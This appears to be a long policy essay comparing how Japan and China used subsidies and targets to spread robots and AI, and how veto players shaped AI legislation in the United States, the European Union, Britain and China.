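Much of the gap in AI use between American and European workers is associated with how strongly employers encourage it, so a government that wants faster adoption has to change employers' incentives. Developmental states have long experience of doing this. The central government sets a target, ministries and local governments back it with subsidies, cheap credit and government purchases, and firms adjust their plans to get the money. Japan used parts of this method for industrial robots around 1980. China has used all of it for robots since about 2013 and for AI since 2017, and in August 2025 it published a plan to spread AI through the whole economy.

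Each step can go wrong. Officials may pick a target they can meet without changing how anyone works. The money may go to firms that would have bought the machine anyway, or to firms that exist mainly to collect subsidies. A firm may install the technology and then barely use it. The robot campaigns have run long enough to show how often some of these failures happen.

### Japan's leases, small-firm loans and safe jobs

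According to GAO's *Industrial Policy* (1982), Japanese companies began importing robots in 1967 and soon made their own, with little or no government help until the late 1970s. Rising pay gave them enough reason to use robots without that help. In 1970 the average robot cost as much as employing one worker for 4.6 years. By 1978 it cost the equivalent of 1.7 years, because labour costs had tripled while robot prices had hardly changed.

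Large manufacturers, led by the carmakers, could pay for robots themselves, so Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry aimed its help at small and medium-sized firms, which had less capital and more trouble attracting workers. In April 1980, 24 robot makers and ten insurance companies set up the Japan Robot Leasing Company with the ministry's backing. Many robot makers had opposed the idea, and a representative of one told GAO that they felt obliged to join because the government supported it. The company paid its members in full for each robot and leased it out for about five years. The state put in no capital, but the Japan Development Bank supplied about 60 per cent of the operating funds as low-interest loans. In its first full year the company signed 52 leases worth 1.14 billion yen, more than twice what it had expected. Ministry officials estimated that small and medium-sized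 firms accounted for 90 per cent of its leases.

The government also gave such firms ten-year loans for robots that took over dirty or dangerous work, with no repayments in the first two years. Any manufacturer that installed a computerised robot could write off an extra 13 per cent of the price in the first year.

These sums were small compared with the market. Japanese makers shipped 78.4 billion yen of robots in 1980, so the leases came to about 1.5 per cent of shipments and the entire safety-loan budget to about 7 per cent. Some industry representatives told GAO that the government helped to create demand, but they acknowledged that the industry would have kept developing without that help. Ministry officials thought it was too early to judge. The schemes probably mattered most to small firms that private leasing companies avoided, and had much less effect on the national total.

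Job security did more to prevent resistance. Many large Japanese companies kept their employees until retirement age, by custom rather than statute, and the courts restricted dismissals. One union usually represented everybody in a company, whatever their trade. A welder replaced by a robot therefore moved to other work in the same company, stayed in the same union, and received bonuses that rose with the company's profits. In a 1983 written agreement, Nissan promised to consult its union before introducing new technology, to train the workers affected, and not to dismiss or downgrade anyone because of it. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, Japanese employers had promised in advance to cover the workers' loss, so unions had little reason to hold out for compensation. Small firms offered less security, but they were short of workers, so robots often filled jobs that nobody wanted.

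Adachi and colleagues later studied the effects of robots in Japan from 1978 to 2017, in research summarised by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. They used the fact that welding robots became much cheaper while assembly robots did not, which gave carmakers a stronger reason to automate than electronics firms. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised a region's employment by 2.2 per cent, whereas similar research on the United States found a fall of 1.6 per cent. Employment in Japan probably rose because robots cut costs in export industries, which then sold more abroad and needed more workers. Hours per worker fell. They did not test whether job security or cheap loans contributed to these results.

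### From Beijing's target to a city's subsidy

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten industries that included robotics. One of its targets was 150 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2020, three times the 2015 level. The plan left most of the spending to local governments.

Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 244 city policies between 2014 and 2023 that paid factories to buy or lease robots. The number of cities with such a policy rose from two in 2014 to 93, about a third of the total, by 2023. Subsidies typically covered 5 to 30 per cent of the cost and averaged 17.5 per cent, or $7,000 on a $40,000 robot. About 85 per cent of the policies set no conditions on the buyer's size or qualifications.

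City leaders had two reasons to subsidize robots: advancing their own careers and supporting local industry. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* describes Chinese technology plans as "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology matters, and officials who visibly act on it can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. The subsidies also favoured local manufacturers. About 43 per cent of the policies Ma found paid only for locally made robots, and another 28 per cent paid more for them. A factory could therefore lose its subsidy by choosing a better robot from another province.

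China passed the target easily. It had 246 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020 and 392 in 2022, close to Japan's 397. However, Chinese factories had strong reasons to automate even without a target. Real wages in manufacturing rose by almost 10 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016, and the working-age population began to shrink in 2015.

*The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 1,115 manufacturers in coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei. In 2015, 8.6 per cent of them used robots, and only 15 per cent of those users, about 14 firms, had received a subsidy. Most early buyers therefore bought robots without a subsidy, but few cities had a scheme at the time, so the survey understates the later role of subsidies. Robots were more common in firms that were larger, paid higher wages or lost more workers through resignations. State-owned firms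 were no more likely than others to use robots, although they should be the easiest for officials to direct. Firms whose chief executive belonged to the Communist Party spent more on robots but no more on ordinary machinery, so political ties probably had some influence.

### Why a subsidy open to everyone favours large firms

Suppose a robot costs 100 and saves a factory 25 a year for five years. To a large firm that can borrow at 5 per cent, those savings are worth 108 today, so it buys the robot even without a subsidy. To a small firm that has to borrow at 20 per cent, they are worth only 75. A subsidy of 17.5 cuts the price to 82.5, which is still too high for the small firm, so only the large firm collects the subsidy.

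A less useful robot, saving 20 a year, is worth 87 to the large firm and 60 to the small one, so with the subsidy the large firm buys it and the small one again does not. The subsidy increases automation, but only where credit was already cheap. With a loan at 5 per cent, the small firm would have bought the first robot without a subsidy. Japan's leases and loans worked on this principle, though on a small scale.

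Ma's results fit the example. The study compared each city that introduced a subsidy with a weighted average of other cities that had followed a similar path until then. After a subsidy began, industrial firms with annual sales above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) increased their revenue by 7.8 per cent and employment by 5.8 per cent, while the number of new manufacturing firms fell by about 14 per cent. Larger firms could automate more cheaply and undercut smaller firms, which made it harder for new ones to survive.

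Ma also put these effects into a model of the Chinese economy. A 20 per cent subsidy in the model raises output by 1.2 per cent but lowers total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 2.4 per cent. Productivity falls because the machines go to firms that can borrow instead of the firms that would use them best. In the model, subsidies of up to 10 per cent leave people slightly better off overall, while subsidies above 20 per cent leave them worse off. The average subsidy in Chinese cities is between 10 and 20 per cent.

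*The Future of Labor* (Cheng, Drozd and colleagues, 2021), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, found that the subsidies changed what firms bought, rather than just paying for machines that large firms would have bought anyway. It uses a survey of 1,618 Chinese manufacturers and compares similar firms that faced different prices for the same equipment because subsidies under Made in China 2025 differed by city and industry. Among firms that were automating, a 1 per cent fall in the cost of automated equipment raised its quantity by about 3.8 per cent relative to production workers and their ordinary tools. At that rate, cutting the cost by 17.5 per cent would roughly double the ratio. Subsidies on this scale also reduced the share of firms' income that went to workers.

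### Chasing subsidies

Subsidies attract suppliers as well as buyers. Ma found that a city's subsidy raised robotics patent applications by 13.6 per cent and the number of robot makers by 29.5 per cent. Ma treats both increases as signs that factories were using more robots, because cities have no direct figures on robot use and most subsidies favoured local makers. But these numbers could also rise because patents and a robotics business help companies get public money. Cheng and colleagues found that the number of registered Chinese firms with "robotics" in their names rose from 221 in 2005 to 6,478 in 2015, doubling every year from 2013. In 2016, subsidies provided 40 per cent of the net profits of four listed robotics companies.

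*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) examined whether the subsidies improved the listed manufacturers that received them. The government never published a list of beneficiaries, and only 109 of nearly 286,000 subsidy records in company accounts named the programme, so Branstetter and Li searched annual reports for firms that mentioned it. Firms almost always did so because they expected to benefit. The study compared 718 such firms with 939 others from 2011 to 2018.

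Firms in the programme received about 20 per cent more in innovation subsidies. In the main estimates, their research spending also rose by about half a percentage point of sales, although the paper's abstract describes the evidence for this as slight. Patents, productivity and profit did not clearly improve. Extending the data to 2021 gave much the same results.

China got the robots it aimed for, but the evidence that its companies improved as a result is weak. The patent result is the least reliable, because officials used patents to choose firms for the programme and those firms were already pulling ahead. A few years may also be too short for new products to appear in the accounts, and the study leaves out unlisted companies, which include most start-ups. The productivity findings still agree with Ma's model, in which subsidised firms grow while the economy uses its resources less efficiently.

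Announced sums are a poor guide to actual spending on robots. In 2015 Guangdong province announced $150 billion for automation and robotics. At $40,000 each, all the robots sold in China in 2016 would have cost about $3.5 billion. Even allowing for several years of spending and the cost of rebuilding production lines around the robots, the $150 billion must have included a great deal of other investment, or money that nobody had yet agreed to spend.

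### What happened to workers

Dongguan, a factory city in Guangdong, began paying firms to replace workers with robots in 2014. By the end of 2015, 1,262 firms had applied and the city reported 71,000 fewer jobs. Its deputy mayor told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that fears of unemployment were a misunderstanding. According to the deputy mayor, more than three-quarters of the firms had kept or increased their staff, and other companies had immediately hired the few workers who left.

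The deputy mayor was defending the city's own policy, but both of the city's figures could be right. A factory that automates can win orders and hire more people while its competitors shrink or close. Cheng and colleagues saw few signs of displacement inside the firms they surveyed, where robots were associated with resignations but not dismissals. Researchers have to look at everyone in the city to find the job losses.

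Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used a survey that followed the same people from 2010 to 2016. They measured each city's exposure to robots from the industries it had in 2000 and the number of robots those industries later installed across China, so a city with many car plants scored high. They used robot growth in the same industries in nine European countries to separate the spread of the technology from other changes in China.

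A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots lowered the chance of having a job by 5 percentage points, or about 7 per cent, and lowered hourly earnings by 8 per cent. People who kept their jobs worked 8 per cent more hours, so their annual earnings hardly changed. Less educated workers, men, and prime-age and older workers lost the most. Many older workers retired early, while younger ones took technical training.

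These are effects of robots, not specifically of subsidies, because the exposure measure does not include what a city paid. They are nearly the reverse of the Japanese results, in which employment rose and hours fell. The contrast is consistent with Japan's institutions having protected its workers, but it does not prove that they did, because the two studies use different methods and cover very different periods. Japan's large employers retrained workers they had promised to keep. Chinese workers had no independent union to bargain for such promises, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lack of one partly explains why workers tolerated the robots.

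### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its plan for spreading AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The name follows Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring traditional industries online. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for the penetration of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

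The State Council did not say what these are percentages of. It counts AI-powered phones and computers, connected cars, household devices and wearables as smart terminals. Suppose that in a city of 100 workers, 70 have bought a phone with AI features, 20 ask a chatbot something at work each week, and 5 use an agent that carries out part of their job. The city's penetration rate could be 70, 20 or 5 percent. Officials who must report progress have a strong incentive to choose the first figure, and people replacing their phones as usual would meet the target in a few years without changing how anyone works.

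In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati regards the numbers as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, and notes that provincial and sectoral plans contain more detailed roadmaps. Sheehan also sees them as signals and adds that such targets are often too vague to measure. On this view, the missing definition does little harm, because the announcement serves its purpose once people respond to it. Without a definition, however, nobody outside government can tell whether the campaign has succeeded. Arcesati suggests judging it by output per worker in each industry, which officials could less easily inflate by choosing a convenient definition.

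The AI Plus plan relies on tools familiar from the robot campaign. The State Council calls for more public funding and government purchasing, national bases for testing applications, affordable computing power, training, and more tolerance of failed trials. It also wants more "patient capital", the term Hall and Soskice used for the money behind German firms, though in China the state would supply or steer much of it.

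Sheehan describes several local responses to China's 2017 national AI plan. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved there. An engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan thinks that many such projects were plainly wasteful, but that the campaign attracted enough money, talent and attention to speed up the whole field.

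### Will it work?

The argument for AI Plus rests largely on the record of the two earlier campaigns. Sheehan, who watched both up close, believes they had a real effect but concedes that officials sometimes claim credit for what was happening anyway. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reports that Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. (The State Council's 90 per cent figure applies to devices and agents, not the economy.) Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other rich cities still have money to spend, and firms elsewhere can copy whatever works there.

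Sheehan also lists "policy as permission" among the reasons for optimism. A hospital director who buys an AI system that fails can point to a national plan that called for hospitals to try AI. Such permission costs the government almost nothing, but it may matter more than it seems. In the seven-country survey, workers' use of AI closely followed their employers' encouragement, and the plan is encouragement on a very large scale from the top of the Chinese state.

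The first argument against this approach is that money is short. Local governments used to fund these campaigns from land sales, which collapsed with the housing market. Sheehan cites a fall in government revenue from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, and describes local governments that delayed paying staff and contractors. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer reports that venture funding for AI start-ups fell again, by nearly half, in early 2025, but the data Sheehan uses show it roughly level with 2024. Both describe investors as wary after the government spent several years cracking down on industries it had earlier promoted.

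These figures date from the plan's first weeks, and funding can recover. The difficulty of adopting AI is a more lasting problem. Under Internet Plus, a restaurant could join a delivery platform and take mobile payments almost at once, since the technology already worked. Singer points out that a hospital needs months or years to fit an AI system to its medical routines, records and legal duties. Start-ups that could do this work need funding, and the state-owned enterprises that the Party can most easily mobilise are not known for technical skill. State firms and local governments rushed to install models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025, and a few months later the newsletter ChinAI described their use of the models as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

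Robots are also easier to subsidise than AI. An inspector can see whether a factory has installed a robot, and the machine's price is a large part of the total cost. An AI licence costs little, and most of the expense lies in reorganising work around it, which is hard to subsidise because officials cannot easily check that it has happened. A subsidy for licences would be easy to claim, but it could raise adoption figures even if nobody used the software.

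There is little independent evidence on how much Chinese workers and firms use AI. The seven-country survey does not include China, and Microsoft's usage data cover parts of the country poorly. China's record with robots suggests that it will meet its AI targets and that large firms in rich cities will gain most, but productivity gains are much less certain.

### When the promoter is also the regulator

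The officials who spread AI in China also have to keep it safe. The AI Plus plan calls on them to put AI into almost every activity and to improve the security assessments and filings that China requires of AI services. City leaders who recruit an AI company, invest in it and buy its products also oversee the people who inspect it.

Suppose a system gives the public a benefit worth 1 but has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm worth 20. The expected harm is 2, so the city should refuse the system. The official in charge earns credit worth 1 for approving it and suffers blame worth 20 if people learn of the harm. If they always learn of it, the expected blame is 2 and the official refuses. If people discover only a quarter of such harms, the expected blame is 0.5 and the official approves. An official in this position will be strict about harms that the public or superiors would notice and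 lax about those that stay hidden.

In China, robots reduced employment in exposed cities through individual job losses spread over several years, and Cheng and colleagues found that government documents promoting robots rarely mentioned the threat to jobs. By contrast, taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cars drew national attention. The AI Plus plan calls for assessing and reducing AI's effects on employment, which Sheehan had not seen before in a Chinese document of that rank. Sheehan also reports rumours that the economic planning agency in charge of the plan is worried enough to have commissioned a major study of AI and unemployment.

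Combining these roles does not always favour speed. A government that can push an industry can also stop it without persuading a court or a legislature. China did so to its technology companies between 2020 and 2023, when the Party put control ahead of growth. Few other governments could halt a dangerous product across a country so quickly. But the leadership uses this power to protect whatever it cares about most, and its use is hard to predict, which is one reason investors hold back.

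The conflict is sharpest in surveillance, because the state buys the system, sets its rules and decides on complaints. AI Plus calls on officials to expand AI in public security, including early warning of threats. People cannot refuse tracking by the Beijing police bureau's cameras, whereas a German works council can block an employer from introducing a device that could monitor staff.

Government promotion of a technology can improve safety if the funding comes with conditions. Japan's ten-year loans paid only for robots that took over dirty or dangerous work. AI Plus similarly promotes AI agents for high-risk jobs and jobs that employers struggle to fill. The weakness of such conditions is that industry may help decide what qualifies. In Japan, the robot industry's association helped choose which machines the safety loans could buy.

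## How veto players slow laws, and when that speeds deployment

China's State Council did not need to win over an opposition party or an independent legislature before it published the AI Plus plan. Most democratic governments have more veto players to satisfy. Some veto players are institutions created by a constitution, such as a president or a second chamber. Others are parties whose votes keep a coalition government in office. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) compares political systems by their capacity to change policy.

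### Three players on one scale

Suppose a law on automated decisions can have any strictness from 0 to 10, and three players must all agree to change it. Their preferred levels are 3, 6 and 9. Each player accepts a change only if the new level is at least as close to the player's own preferred level as the current one is.

The law now stands at 4. The player at 3 is one point away, so it accepts only laws between 2 and 4. The player at 6 accepts only laws between 4 and 8, and the player at 9 accepts nothing below 4. Since 4 is the only position all three accept, the law stays where it is, although two of the three want it stricter.

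A change in technology can then weaken the law even though its text is unchanged. If the law covers decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, it will catch very few once insurers start to use AI that writes every decision and leaves a claims handler to click "approve". Its effective strictness then falls to 1. The player at 3 is now two points away from the law and accepts anything from 1 to 5. The other two players also accept anything in that range, so the three can agree on any point in it.

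The new law depends on who writes the proposal. The player at 3 would propose 3. Either of the others would propose 5, the strictest law that the player at 3 will accept. Either law is then stuck again, because the players can never agree to move from a point between 3 and 9. If they choose 5, new technology can weaken the law to 3 before they can agree to strengthen it. Law made this way tends to stay the same for years and then change by a large amount at once.

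The number of veto players alone doesn't determine how hard a law is to change. Removing the player at 6 changes nothing, because that player accepts every change that the other two both accept. But removing the player at 3 lets the law move from 4 to as far as 8. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis therefore argues that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or when their positions are further apart.

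Tsebelis tested this on labour law in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), which counted significant laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer of them. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, thinks such tests are harder than they look because a researcher has to decide who counts as a veto player, whether a small coalition party can block as firmly as a second chamber, and what each player wants. If the researcher infers these preferences from the laws that passed, the model will always fit.

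### What the vetoes protect

When veto players disagree, the existing rule stays in place, whether it is strict or lax. Deadlock therefore lets sales continue where anyone may sell a product unless a law forbids it, but keeps a product off the market where selling it requires permission and the people who grant permission cannot agree.

Deadlock slows deployment when a product needs approval first, as with genetically modified crops in Europe. Farmers cannot plant a new variety until the EU approves it, and member states have almost never reached the majority needed to approve or reject one. The European Commission may then decide, but it has mostly delayed decisions on planting. The EU approved a pest-resistant maize in 1998, and 25 years later it was still the only modified crop that European farmers grew commercially. In the United States, where regulators decided in the 1980s that existing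 laws were enough, most maize was genetically modified by the late 2000s.

Most AI software is allowed by default, since a bank does not usually need a licence to use a chatbot. For such products, having many veto players should speed deployment, at least until the law changes.

### Washington and the states

In the United States, Senate rules add to the approvals a federal law needs. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and neither party has had that many seats since 2010. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on AI, so companies could still release AI products unless an older law prevented it.

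When Congress doesn't act, states are free to write their own laws. In most states one party controls the governorship and both chambers, so the veto players' positions are closer. California, New York and Illinois, all under Democratic control, have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Even so, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill from his own party in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later.

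Large technology companies wanted Congress to block state AI laws, a power known as pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only budget measures, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States would have had to choose between the money and their AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers also backed it.

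The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that it would threaten state laws on child safety and privacy. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, she and Cruz agreed to cut it from ten years to five and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was narrower than the vote suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. Although the moratorium avoided the 60-vote rule, it failed because its supporters could not keep their own party united.

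Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new wording, and IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* named the annual defence bill as a possible way to pass it. Congress passed the defence bill without the preemption wording.

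Trump then acted alone, through an executive order of 11 December titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for ways federal rules might override state ones. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order also called for a draft federal law that would pre-empt them, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

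This federal effort has displaced little state law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department met its deadline, and by late June the Commerce Department had published neither its list nor its funding conditions. On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a draft statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

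Colorado is the only place where the campaign may have changed a law. Its 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, alleging that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jung counts the pause in enforcement that followed as a win for the department. But Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that Colorado's attorney general joined the other two parties in asking the court to suspend the timetable because legislators might soon replace the act.

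Colorado's legislators replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuit against it, with a version based on giving people notice. EPIC objected that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit probably added pressure, but legislators had already postponed the act once, and Governor Jared Polis had signed the original with misgivings.

### Buying agreement in Congress

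In the one-scale model, where players differ only on how strict the rules should be, opposing players have nothing to trade. The American dispute is also about whether states or the federal government should write the rules, which makes a bargain possible. Republicans might accept some federal duties for AI developers, and Democrats might give up some state laws in exchange. The proposals have moved steadily toward such a bargain.

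| Proposal | State rules it would displace | What Congress would add |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, June 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | The same with more exemptions, for five years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | A national framework for developers |
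| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic risk: transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties on those subjects, and a power to suspend a dangerous model |
| Revised approach, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Federal duties that states may exceed |

The last three come from a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, although the November revision is Trahan's alone. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft a true compromise that "everyone hates". It opposed passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. A House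 Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a starting point for talks.

The FRONTIER Act gave up much more. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, it would displace state laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois, but only where they place new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI. In return, large developers would have to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

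Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's November summary calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. This makes a floor more likely to pass there, but it widens the distance between two veto players, the House and a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard. A federal law will therefore need a better trade than any offered so far.

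Deadlock in Congress has spared AI developers federal restrictions, but it has also blocked the federal pre-emption that would override state ones. A company that finds it cheaper to build one product than fifty may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. How much this has slowed deployment is uncertain, since supporters of pre-emption mostly cite the number of state laws rather than products that companies delayed or cancelled.

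### The AI Act's three years

The European Union has more veto players than the United States, yet it passed a general AI law. Only the Commission can propose a law, and both the European Parliament and the Council must approve it. Ministers from the member states vote in the Council, where approval takes at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators struck a deal that December after three days of talks. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to take effect in stages over the following years.

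Each player won concessions. Parliament had voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places. National governments insisted on exceptions for the police, such as searches for abducted people or suspects in serious crimes, normally with a judge or other independent authority approving each use in advance. They also kept military and national security systems exempt from the law. Parliament won a ban on most AI that reads emotions at work or in schools.

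General-purpose models caused the hardest dispute, because the 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them and OpenAI released ChatGPT halfway through the process. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The three countries had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, so with one more state they could have blocked the Act. France and Germany also had young developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final Act imposed binding rules, with light duties for most general-purpose models, heavier ones for the most capable, and a code of practice to fill in the detail.

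The EU could agree on an AI law when Congress could not, partly because its veto players were less willing to go without a common law. Without one, each of the 27 member countries could have written its own, and governments with very different views on police cameras all preferred a single market to that. Many members of Congress prefer California's law to a weak federal one, so they can accept a patchwork of state laws.

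Companies kept deploying AI while the EU negotiated its AI law, and ChatGPT reached millions of Europeans in 2023 before any such law was in force. Regulators could still intervene, using powers that earlier lawmakers had given them. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks until it had made changes. The authority acted within days, while the new law took more than three years.

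Now that the Act is in force, the same vetoes make it hard to change. The EU postponed some of the Act's duties in 2026, but only after the Commission, Parliament and Council had all agreed again.

### Britain's missing bill

The British government needs hardly anyone else's agreement to pass a law. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, and in July 2024 it won a majority of more than 170 in the House of Commons. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans, it said it would seek "appropriate legislation" for those companies. By December 2026 there was still no government AI bill.

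The House of Lords has tried to regulate AI, so it cannot explain why Britain has been slow to pass AI laws. In 2025 it voted repeatedly to amend a data bill so that AI companies would have to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons rejected the amendments each time, and the Lords gave way. In May 2024 the Lords had also passed a private member's bill by the Conservative peer Chris Holmes that would have created an AI authority, but it died when Parliament dissolved for the election.

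The more likely reason is that ministers have not wanted a law enough. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The previous Conservative government, which also had a large majority, decided in 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and competition.

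In the model, Britain is a single veto player whose preferences are close to existing law. Having few veto players allows change but doesn't make it likely, so the theory predicts little about such a country without knowing what its government wants. Britain and the United States have ended up with similar policies despite opposite constitutional starting points. Neither has a general national AI law, and both allow deployment by default. The British policy is less secure because a prime minister with a majority could overturn it within about a year, so a company that plans around British rules has to keep watching the cabinet.

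### China's fast rules and what they cost

China shows how quickly a government can write rules when it faces few obstacles. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Chinese regulators had already made rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, proposed in 2021.

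Regulators finished the rules quickly despite objections. The draft required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. After comments from companies and academics, the regulators asked only for effective measures to improve the data, and they excluded systems that a company does not offer to the public. Seven government bodies issued the final rules together, so they must have done some bargaining, but they lacked the power to hold out against the Party leadership.

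In 2020 and 2021, investors saw how quickly the Chinese government could act against companies. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised about $34 billion, a record at the time. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. In July regulators opened a security review of Didi, a ride-hailing company, two days after its shares began trading in New York, and then ordered app stores to remove its app. Later that month the government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which destroyed most of the industry's value in a few days.

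Some of these decisions had good reasons. Ant's lending put much of the risk on banks, and European and American regulators were also pursuing large platforms on competition grounds. The damage came from sudden rule changes that no one could do much to contest.

Stable rules matter even to a company that can live with strict ones. Suppose an investment costs 100 and returns 130 if the rules stay lenient but only 40 if officials reverse them. With a 40 per cent chance of reversal, the expected return is 94, so the investor stays away. The investor will instead choose a country whose rules are stricter but certain to last, and allow a return of 110.

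The crackdown was only one cause of the fall in private investment in Chinese AI after 2021. Interest rates rose around the world, China's property market collapsed, pandemic controls hurt its economy, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Chinese leaders evidently thought they needed to restore confidence. Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law promising private firms equal treatment took effect that May, though the leaders who made that promise can withdraw it.

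### Do political constraints raise investment?

Witold Henisz, a management scholar, used this reasoning to build an index of political constraints that covers most countries. In the three-player example, a law anywhere between the two most distant players, from 3 to 9, was stuck. If each player's preferred point is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the stuck range covers on average a third of the scale with two players, half with three and three-fifths with four, so each extra player adds less than the one before. The index starts from this kind of calculation, then lowers a country's score where one party controls several branches of government.

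Henisz's *The Institutional Environment for Infrastructure Investment* (2002) used two centuries of data from more than 100 countries and found more investment in infrastructure where political constraints made policy harder to change. The effect should be strongest in infrastructure because a telephone company can't take its cables away if a government cuts the prices it may charge. The state can therefore create the same hold-up problem as a union.

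David Stasavage's *Private Investment and Political Institutions* (2002) adds a qualification that fits China well. Countries with checks and balances had higher private investment on average, but investment varied much more among countries without them, and some of those attracted plenty. A government without these checks can win investors' trust in other ways, such as a long record of growth, though it can lose that trust faster.

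Constraints can also make a government less responsive to pressure. *Interest Groups, Veto Points, and Electricity Infrastructure Deployment* (2006), by Henisz and Bennet Zelner, examines state-owned electricity companies in 78 countries from 1970 to 1994. Utilities built less capacity where industrial customers made up more of the market, which Henisz and Zelner interpreted as a check on wasteful projects. The link was weaker in countries with more veto points, because politicians with less room to act responded less to any interest group.

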